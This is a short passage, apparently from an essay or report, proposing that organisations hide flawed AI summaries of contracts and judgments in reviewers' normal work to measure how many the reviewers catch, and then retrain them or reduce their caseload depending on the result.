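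For contracts and judgments, an organisation could combine these measures at modest cost. It could hide a few flawed summaries in each reviewer's normal work and record how many they catch, to estimate *d* directly. Reviewers who catch few could spend time reading without AI and then take the test again. If even the best reviewers catch few with eight minutes per file, more training is unlikely to solve the problem, and the organisation would have to give reviewers fewer files.
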